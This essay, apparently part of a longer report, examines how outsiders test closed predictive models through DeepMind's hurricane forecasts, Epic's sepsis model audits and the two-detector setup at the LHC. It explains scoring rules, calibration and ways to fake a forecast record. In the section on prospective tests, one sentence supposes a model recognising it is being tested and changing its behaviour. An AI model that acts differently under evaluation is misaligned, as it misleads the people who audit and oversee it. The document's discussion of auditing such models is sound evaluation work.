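The people who scored the model were not fully independent of DeepMind. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, listed first and second on the NHC's report, also co-authored DeepMind's *Nature* paper. So did Franklin and Kate Musgrave of Colorado State University, whose team evaluated the model before the season. Google DeepMind (2025) quoted her team's finding that the model matched or beat the best operational models.

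These ties are less troubling because the NHC's scoring method is older than DeepMind's model, and both the forecasts and the best tracks are public. A sceptic can recompute the averages without trusting the people who first calculated them. The NHC also publishes the error of each individual official forecast back to 1970.

The best tracks themselves are harder to check. DeepMind trained its model on past best tracks, including the NHC's, and the NHC then scored the model against new ones. If NHC analysts tend to underestimate the winds in a certain kind of storm, the model could learn to do the same and score well for it. Physics-based models would get no such benefit. Shared errors are less of a problem for a storm's position, which satellites often show clearly.

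The record is also incomplete because the NHC did not have DeepMind's forecasts early in the season. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, including Erick, which strengthened much faster than the NHC predicted before hitting Mexico. Leaving Erick out is fair because the NHC drops it for every model, but the comparison does not show how DeepMind would have done on one of the season's hardest storms to forecast.

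One *Nature* referee pointed out that comparing models only when all of them make a forecast favours cautious systems, which might miss many storms but do very well on the few they predict. A scorer can expose this by also reporting how often each model detects a storm. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reported an average detection rate of about 79% for FGN on 53 storms from 2025.

### Scoring a probability

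The NHC's figures measure how close the average of DeepMind's 50 runs came to the actual storm. An average position contains no probabilities, so these figures can't show whether the model is calibrated. Testing calibration requires scoring probability forecasts, such as the 70% chance of hurricane-force winds in Kingston.

The most common method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the winds arrive and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not.

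The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the winds arrive and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if they do not. A forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, however good the rest of the record is.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The table shows how the expected score of a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% varies with the chance they state.

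| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected simple error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

The last column uses a scoring rule that is not proper. It scores the difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

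Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is q and state p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

For a quantity such as wind speed, meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold (will the wind exceed 60 knots, 61 knots and so on). DeepMind trained its model to minimise this score, so the training rewarded well-calibrated probabilities.

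Alet and colleagues report that the model's probabilities for tracks and wind speeds were more reliable than those of the European Centre's ensemble. But DeepMind did its main tests of these probabilities on storms from 2023 and 2024, after they had happened. To keep the test fair, it used versions trained only on earlier years. Until DeepMind released the weights, outsiders had to trust that it had done so.

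*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* provides some evidence from 2025, using a form of the logarithmic score. For about 90% of the 41 storms the researchers kept for this comparison, FGN gave a higher probability density to the storm's actual location than the European ensemble did. But FGN tended to underestimate wind speeds at short and medium range. The cyclone model may not share this bias, because it is closely related to FGN but has special training on storm strength that FGN lacks.

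### Calibration without useful information

A reliability diagram shows how well forecasts are calibrated. An analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as all those between 60% and 70%, and plots a point for each bin. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average stated probability, and the vertical axis shows how often the event happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. If storms form after 30% of the forecasts that gave them a 20% chance, the point lies above the diagonal because the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

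The NHC publishes diagrams like this for its own forecasts of whether an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. In 2025, it made 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic. Cangialosi and colleagues found the two-day forecasts generally well calibrated, though cyclones formed slightly more often than the forecasters expected when they gave chances of 70% to 90%. In the seven-day outlooks, the forecasters were too cautious when they gave chances of 10% to 30%.

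Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose 60 of 200 disturbances become cyclones. Anna gives each a 30% chance of becoming a cyclone. Ben gives 50 of them a 90% chance, and 45 of those develop. He gives the other 150 a 10% chance, and 15 develop. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help a shipping company decide which areas to avoid.

Ben has the better average Brier score, 0.09 to Anna's 0.21. The average score equals the uncertainty in the events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a reward for separating likely events from unlikely ones. For both forecasters, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the penalty is zero. Anna earns no reward because she gives every disturbance the same probability, while Ben earns 0.12.

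A developer who advertises only good calibration may be hiding a useless model, because a forecaster who always states the average frequency can also be well calibrated. The National Hurricane Center guards against this in its track and intensity tests by comparing each forecast with a simple baseline. Anyone testing a closed model's probabilities can do the same by reporting how much the model improves on always stating the average frequency.

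### How many predictions an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to test a model's calibration on claims that it gives a 70% chance. For n independent claims, the share that come true has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. A margin of five percentage points requires n = 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05², or about 320 claims whose outcomes are known. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

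The auditor can test a model that is supposed to fail very rarely by counting its predictions without an error. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So after about 300 trials without an error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If there is one failure, the auditor needs about 473 trials to say the same.

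One hurricane season provides few forecasts for testing calibration. The NHC's 664 forecasts of cyclone formation used eleven possible probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, so there were about 60 forecasts per probability on average. With 60 independent forecasts at 70%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the slight bias at 70% to 90% could easily be chance. The NHC sensibly publishes three-year diagrams as well.

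The forecasts are not independent. The NHC's 72-hour comparison for the Atlantic used 103 forecasts but at most 11 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors. Suppose each storm supplies ten forecasts at 70%, and the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.5. The auditor then needs 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many forecasts, or about 1,800 instead of 320, from 180 storms. At the 2025 rate of 13 storms a year, that would take about 14 Atlantic seasons, so it makes sense to use storms from every ocean.

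When Alet and colleagues tested whether one model was significantly better than another, they resampled whole cyclones instead of individual forecasts, because forecasts of the same cyclone are not independent. Treating them as independent could make a difference that came from only two or three storms look significant.

Results from single storms are even weaker evidence, because people can find a storm to support almost any ranking of the models. NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, judged DeepMind's model the best at forecasting the track of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. But *FAST-ML* (2026) describes a rival model whose forecasts came closer than DeepMind's to the peak winds of Hurricanes Rafael and Beryl in 2024.

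### Sealed predictions and how to fake a record

DeepMind had to publish its forecasts openly, because people needed them before the storms arrived. Other developers might want to keep a prediction secret until they know the outcome. A drug company, for example, could lose a valuable idea by publishing a predicted structure early. It can still prove later that it made the prediction in time, by using a hash commitment:

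1. The company writes the prediction in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date.
4. Once the outcome is known, it publishes the file. Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If the file said only "yes" or "no", a rival could hash both words and see which one matched. A modern hash function also makes it practically impossible for the company to find a different file with the same hash, so the company cannot change its answer.

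But the company could commit to every possible answer. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways. A company with no forecasting skill can write a file for each combination and publish all the hashes under different names. After the events, it reveals the one file with ten correct answers and never mentions the other 1,023. The record looks impressive because somebody guessing honestly would do this well only once in 1,024 attempts. The file also matches its published hash, since the company did write it in advance.

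The remedy is a registry that logs and numbers every prediction, links it to an identified owner and sets a date for opening its file. If the owner misses that date, the registry should count the file as a failure. It should also link all of a company's models and subsidiaries, or the company could spread its 1,024 files among them.

Even a perfect registry contains only the predictions that people submit. A company could run a model on 500 questions and register the 50 answers it feels surest of. The registry would record those 50 correctly, but readers would learn little about the other 450. To prevent this, the registry has to fix the list of questions before the company sees the model's answers.

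### Can an ignorant forecaster pass the test?

Suppose the registry works and nobody cheats. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still achieve good calibration in the long run. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Foster later found a simpler method, which works roughly like this:

1. For each probability from 0% to 100%, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many events happened after that forecast, minus how many should have happened.
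2. If any tally is exactly zero, the forecaster states that probability.
3. Otherwise, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring probabilities, say 40% and 41%, where events have happened too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because events cannot happen too rarely after a 0% forecast or too often after a 100% forecast.
4. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the tallies.

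Rain helps the tally at 41% and hurts the one at 40%, while dry weather does the reverse. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. Over time, each probability the forecaster often uses will match the observed frequency to within about a percentage point.

The proof assumes that the weather does not depend on the forecaster's latest random choice. If it did, it might rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and stay dry otherwise, and no method would be calibrated.

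*The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (Alvaro Sandroni, 2003) extended the result from calibration to a much wider class of tests. It covers any test that ends after a fixed number of predictions, uses only those predictions and their outcomes, and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities has a random strategy that passes at least as reliably, whatever the outcomes are.

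The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew how nature was choosing the outcomes would pass by stating the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, implies that one random strategy does just as well whatever nature chooses. The proof shows that this strategy exists, but finding it could take an enormous amount of computing.

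In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni obtained a similar result for tests with no fixed end, as long as the decision to fail a forecaster depends only on the predictions and outcomes so far. They also showed that some tests can catch an ignorant forecaster, but these tests require predictions for situations that have not arisen, such as what the forecaster would say on Friday if it rained on Thursday. A forecaster who publishes only one live prediction at a time never supplies these predictions, but anyone with access to the full model can generate them.

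These theorems apply to tests that a forecaster with the true probabilities would almost always pass. Requiring an average track error below 70 nautical miles is a different kind of test, because if hurricanes moved unpredictably, even a forecaster who knew every probability exactly would fail it. Since hurricanes are partly predictable, a forecaster can pass with real knowledge of them, but not just by balancing its tallies of forecasts and outcomes. The theorems therefore do not imply that DeepMind's model might be ignorant, though they are a bigger problem for a developer whose only evidence is good calibration.

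#### Comparing forecasters

An uninformed forecaster also has more trouble passing a test when an informed one takes it too. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters is informed, unless their predictions become nearly the same. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart reached a related conclusion in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008).

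The basic idea is to compare the probabilities that forecasters gave to what happened. Suppose Clara gives each of 20 independent events an 80% chance, David gives each 50%, and 16 of them happen. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio of Clara's probability to David's by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each one that does not multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Clara therefore gave the full set of results 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47, times the probability that David did. Comparing logarithmic scores gives the same ranking.

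This approach needs at least one skilled forecaster, because comparing two unskilled ones will still produce a winner. It also can't detect copying. A forecaster who waited for the other models' hurricane forecasts and averaged them would do quite well, and combinations like HCCA do this openly. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than HCCA at 72 hours in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, so its results are unlikely to come from copying the models in that combination.

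#### Limiting computation

Sandroni's ignorant forecaster may need unlimited computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that runs quickly, but that an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are too hard for any practical machine. Sandroni's theorem still holds, but if the problems are that hard, no real forecaster could use it to guarantee a pass on this test.

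In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kim and colleagues proposed a different way to evaluate a model that gives each person a probability of, say, developing a disease. Flipping a coin for each person, weighted by the model's probability, produces a set of made-up outcomes. The model passes if no test from a chosen set can distinguish these from the real outcomes.

This requirement gets stricter as the tests get more information. If the tests use only data about people and their outcomes, the model's average prediction must match the average outcome in every group the tests can pick out. If they also use the model's probabilities, the model must be calibrated within each group. Stricter versions let the tests query the model about other people or read its code. Dwork and colleagues found that these versions can be much harder to satisfy, and argued that auditors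 should be able to query a model instead of only examining its past predictions.

Passing those tests shows only that nobody using them can tell the model's probabilities from the true ones, which may be enough for a hospital or an insurer. DeepMind's 2025 record let outsiders examine past predictions, and its 2026 release lets them query the model about storms that never happened.

### Where prospective tests do not work

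Some predictions take too long to resolve. If a model predicts which patients will benefit from a drug over ten years, its developer will probably have replaced it before the results arrive. Even for hurricanes, where results come sooner, DeepMind began running an updated model, WeatherNext 2, in October 2025, before the season had ended. A track record applies to the version that made the predictions, and a newer version may be better or worse.

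Rare events cause a similar difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses, an auditor needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Even in 2025, which had the second-highest number on record, the Atlantic had only three Category 5 hurricanes. An auditor checking only forecasts for such storms might wait decades for a useful sample.

A single outcome cannot show whether the probability given for a one-off event was correct. If a model gives a 70% chance that a treaty will collapse by 2030, the auditor can only group that prediction with other 70% predictions and check whether about 70% of them came true. This helps only if the model is about as reliable on treaties as on the other subjects in the group. The European Centre's AI model was not equally reliable even on the track and strength of the same storm.

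The test is also much weaker if the model's owner chooses the questions. A company could ask its model 320 easy questions and earn an excellent score, then sell the model for much harder work. Hurricane forecasters can hardly do this, because they don't choose the storms and the NHC scores everyone on the same ones. In fields without a regular supply of new events to predict, outsiders would have to write the questions. They would also have to keep the model from recognising that it is being tested, in case that changes its behaviour.

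## The Epic sepsis model: outsiders test a closed clinical predictor

A hospital can check an outside developer's model without the developer's help by comparing the model's predictions about patients with its own records of what happened to them. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis.

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the body's organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, and doctors often miss them.

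Epic Systems, the model's maker, sells medical records software. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic added the sepsis model in 2018. Fierce Healthcare reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model by 2021.

The original version was a logistic regression, a simple kind of statistical model. Every 20 minutes, it multiplied values from a patient's record by fixed weights, added up the results and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chose a threshold, and the software alerted staff when a patient's score reached it. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

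Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and that customers could read the model's accuracy figures on a company website. Scientists elsewhere had no such access. The Michigan researchers complained that hospitals were relying on "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

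### What the area under the curve measures

In its documents, Epic rated the model by its *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not.

Suppose two patients develop sepsis, with scores of 9 and 4, and three do not, with scores of 7, 3 and 2. Pairing each sepsis patient with each of the others gives six pairs. The sepsis patient has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 4 against 7), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

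The name comes from a graph that plots the share of sepsis patients flagged against the share of other patients flagged at each alert threshold. As the threshold falls, the software flags more patients in both groups. The area under the resulting line equals the probability described above.

The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it does not measure calibration or depend on which threshold a hospital picks. It also differs from accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, though Tech Brew (2021) described an AUC of 0.63 as being "correct 63% of the time". If 7% of patients have sepsis, a program that never raises an alert is correct for about 93% of them, but its AUC is only 0.5.

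### The Michigan test

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published their test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They described it as the first independent validation. They took the scores that the model had already produced at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared them with the patients' records. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. (The NHLBI, a US government health institute, supported the research.)

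The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and earlier studies with its customers. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It also flagged 18% of hospitalisations (about 6,900), of which only 12% involved sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

One in eight of the Epic sepsis model's alerts is correct, which is better than picking patients at random and finding one case in about fifteen. But staff who get seven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

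### Epic's objections

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic called the researchers' set-up hypothetical. Epic said they had skipped the tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold that suited only a team trying to flag as many possible cases as it could. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms.

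This is a fair point about the number of alerts, although Michigan's threshold was within Epic's suggested range. But the model missed 67% of sepsis cases at that threshold, and it would have missed more at a higher one. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC.

Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients were 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and the researchers seem to have cited the same result to show how little the model added. By the researchers' figures, staff would have received alerts about roughly 38 patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each alert causes and how much earlier treatment would have helped, neither of which the study measured.

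Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but billing codes were imprecise. He also said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Hospitals want warnings about cases that doctors have not yet recognised.

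Another group's result suggests that the definition of sepsis mattered. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cull and colleagues, who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model. That matches the top of Epic's range, though the patients were also different.

### Which predictions should count?

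Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 with a score of 3. At 10:00, a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so the score jumps to 9. At noon, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Researchers who count every score before noon would credit the model with two hours' warning, but those who count only the scores before the doctor acted would find no warning, because the score was still 3.

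This is a form of *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs reveal the answer it is supposed to predict. It differs from the data leakage that critics suspected in IsoDDE's tests, because it can occur even when none of the test cases were in the training data.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. The last two columns use a score threshold of 6.

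| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so by the strictest measure, an alert carried almost no information. That measure treated orders for both tests and treatments as signs of suspicion, though an alert might still help after a doctor has ordered a test. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC rose only to 0.55.

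Part of the drop occurred because the record gives any model less information early in a stay. The researchers built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model relied partly on what doctors had already noticed.

In these results, the AUC for one model at one hospital ranges from excellent to useless, depending on which scores are included. A hospital would have needed to know how Epic calculated its figure of 0.83 to know how well to expect the model to perform.

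### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The study therefore did not prompt the project, but may have influenced it. The new model, version 2, uses a large set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis, and let hospitals retrain the model on their own records.

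*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test of version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis, version 2 still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes their favourable result more persuasive than one from Epic's own staff.

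The test favored the model in one respect. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored version 2's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, the model would have caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

False alarms remained common. Hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

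Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, after retraining it on local records. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under one that the CDC uses to track cases. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. Most of their tests for label leakage found little or no drop in the AUC, but under Sepsis-3 it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

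*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reported a less favourable result. The researchers tested version 2 at three hospitals in the Boston area without retraining it. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86. But a nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When the researchers instead compared patients hour by hour on whether they would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

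Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85, when they judged individual scores as predictions of sepsis within 12 hours. Retraining may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also calculated their figures differently. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour of the stay, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, could not improve their model's result.

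### Why the hospital could run the test

According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), Epic's model had already scored every patient during normal care, so Kamran and colleagues only had to pull the scores and analyse them. They did not need the model's code or weights. The 2021 team had also worked from stored scores.

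This test resembled the National Hurricane Center's test of Google DeepMind's forecasts. The software recorded each sepsis score before anyone knew the outcome, and Epic did not choose the patients. But Epic and the researchers had not agreed in advance on how to judge a prediction, as hurricane forecasters had, so they could look at similar records and disagree about how good the model was.

An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models might put "insurmountable barriers" in the way of local testing. Version 2 is more complex than version 1, but hospitals tested it the same way because the test uses only scores and outcomes. Complexity is a bigger obstacle to explaining why a model fails than to testing it. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues could suggest antibiotics as one cause of failure because they knew version 1 used them as an input.

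Only Epic's customers can easily run this kind of test, and other scientists can't easily recheck it. Tuttle and colleagues could not release their data because of restrictions on research with patient records. But other hospitals can replicate the study with their own patients, and several have. Their results may differ for good reasons. For example, Wong and colleagues found that version 2 did worse at specialist centres, which treat more complicated cases.

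The larger weakness is that the 2021 study appeared about three years after Epic released the model, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Some had a financial reason to use it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes an investigation by STAT, a medical news outlet, into payments Epic made to hospitals that used its algorithms.

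Test results are also harder to interpret when a model is already in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which form part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. An alert may also lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes a useful alert look like a false alarm.

Mass General Brigham avoided both problems with a silent trial, in which the software calculated and stored scores for more than five months without showing them to clinicians. A hospital can run such a trial before it relies on a closed model, and the developer does not have to reveal how the model works.

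### Did secrecy hide the problem?

Secrecy probably delayed the criticism. If Epic had published its definition of sepsis and its rule for counting predictions in 2018, researchers without access to the model could have objected to both before any hospital tested it.

Customers could see the formula and the accuracy figures, yet an independent validation took about three years to appear. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them. The delay may have been partly because people who could have checked the model did not.

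Epic kept version 2 proprietary too, but this time its figures were fairly close to what outsiders found. In a Microsoft Teams meeting, Epic told Wong and colleagues that version 2 had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, which was close to their own result. So a closed model's reported accuracy can be about right, though outsiders had to test this one to find out.

Researchers at Northwell Health combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Three of the five tools, including the sepsis model (average AUC 0.65), did worse than the ranges Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. The review did not include open models, which also often do worse at new hospitals. To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to compare how far open and closed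 models fall short of their developers' claims.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study was published, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 of its sepsis model.

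## ATLAS and CMS: two detectors at one collider

A hospital can test a closed sepsis model on its own patients, but a physicist who doubts a result from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) cannot repeat the experiment elsewhere. The LHC, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any other machine can reach. Physicists therefore built two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on its 27-kilometre ring. Each has a team of more than 3,000 physicists, who analyse their own detector's collisions.

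The two teams submitted their first plans on 1 October 1992, according to CERN's *ATLAS and CMS celebrate their 25th anniversaries*. CERN Courier reports that everyone involved knew there was money for only two such detectors, and that a review committee provisionally chose ATLAS and CMS in June 1993.

### Different hardware, shared theory

Each detector surrounds a collision point with layers of instruments. A tracker records how much the paths of charged particles bend in a magnetic field, which gives their momentum. Calorimeters stop most particles and measure their energy. The outer layers detect muons, heavier relatives of the electron that pass through the inner layers.

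| Part | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | A thin 2-tesla coil around the tracker, and huge doughnut-shaped magnets for muons | One 3.8-tesla coil, 6 metres across, that also encloses the calorimeters |
| Tracker | Silicon near the beam, thin straw tubes further out | Silicon throughout |
| Calorimeter for electrons and photons | Lead and liquid argon | About 76,000 lead tungstate crystals |
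| Muon detectors | In the open field of the doughnut-shaped magnets | Between layers of iron |

Because of these differences, one hardware fault is unlikely to affect both results. The CMS crystals, for example, need careful control of temperature and humidity. If that control failed, CMS might measure the wrong energy for a photon, but the liquid argon in ATLAS would be unaffected.

In *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, Grannis and Montgomery (2023) found that ATLAS and CMS perform about equally well, although their designers made opposite choices for many parts. They suggest that the greatest benefit of having two detectors may come from having two groups of physicists, because each group develops its own methods for problems such as calibrating energies and separating overlapping collisions.

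But the experiments also have a lot in common. Their detectors receive protons from the same beams. Both teams rely on the same theoretical calculations of how often a collision should produce each kind of particle. They simulate collisions with some of the same programs, such as PYTHIA and POWHEG, and both use Geant4 to simulate how particles pass through the detector. An error in Geant4 could mislead both teams. To reduce this risk, they compare the simulations with real measurements of familiar particles and correct for any differences.

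### Blind analysis and the Higgs boson

In *blind analysis*, researchers fix their methods before they see the result, so they can't adjust the methods until they get the answer they want. Junk and Lyons (2020), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, give an example of why this matters. In 1981, experimenters at Stanford reported fractional electric charges in 14 of 39 measurements on small metal spheres. This suggested that quarks, which physicists had seen only inside larger particles, could exist on their own. But the experimenters had chosen which runs to keep and which corrections to apply while looking at the charges. Luis Alvarez suggested that a computer add a hidden random number to each charge and remove it only after the experimenters had made those choices. They published no further results.

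ATLAS and CMS used blind analysis in their search for the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the Standard Model. In data from 2011, both had seen hints of a particle with a mass of about 125 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV), at 2.9 sigma for ATLAS and 3.1 for CMS. Sigma measures how surprising a result would be if there were no new particle. At three sigma, chance would produce a result at least that strong about once in 740 tries. Particle physicists normally require five sigma, or about one in 3.5 million, before they claim a discovery.

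For the 2012 data, CMS formally approved its selection rules before anyone looked at the region where the Higgs might appear. ATLAS tuned its two most important searches on simulations and froze them before looking. But only part of the evidence was fully blind, because the final ATLAS figure also used 2011 collisions that its members had already studied.

The teams also kept their results from each other. Their leaders, Fabiola Gianotti of ATLAS and Joe Incandela of CMS, wrote in CERN's *Higgs10* that they exchanged results almost daily but did not pass them on to their teams. Only they and CERN's director-general knew both teams' results. Symmetry's *When was the Higgs actually discovered?* includes a few other senior managers in this group and mentions rumours among theorists. Rumours do less harm once a team has fixed its methods, because it can no longer adjust them to match its rival's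 result.

On 4 July 2012, both teams announced signals of about five sigma. In the papers that followed, the ATLAS Collaboration's *Observation of a New Particle* (2012) gave a significance of 5.9 sigma and a mass of 126.0 GeV, and the CMS Collaboration's *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012) gave 5.0 sigma and 125.3 GeV. The masses differed by 0.7 GeV. The combined uncertainty on that difference was about 0.85 GeV, so the two results agreed well. CMS has since measured the mass as 125.065 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.088, according to the CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?*

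### Mistakes that a second detector caught

The Higgs result was right, so it does not show whether a second detector would have exposed an error. Better evidence comes from the Tevatron, an American collider that ran until 2011 and also had two general-purpose detectors, CDF and DØ. Grannis and Montgomery, who both worked on DØ, describe errors by each team.

In 2011, CDF reported signs of an unknown particle with a mass of 144 GeV, at a little over three sigma. DØ used almost the same procedure on its own collision data and found no sign of the particle. DØ had made its own mistake in 2008, when it announced a particle called the Ωb with a mass of 6.165 GeV. A year later CDF measured 6.054 GeV, and LHCb, a more specialised detector at the LHC, later agreed with CDF. DØ never found its error, but conceded that physicists should disregard its result.

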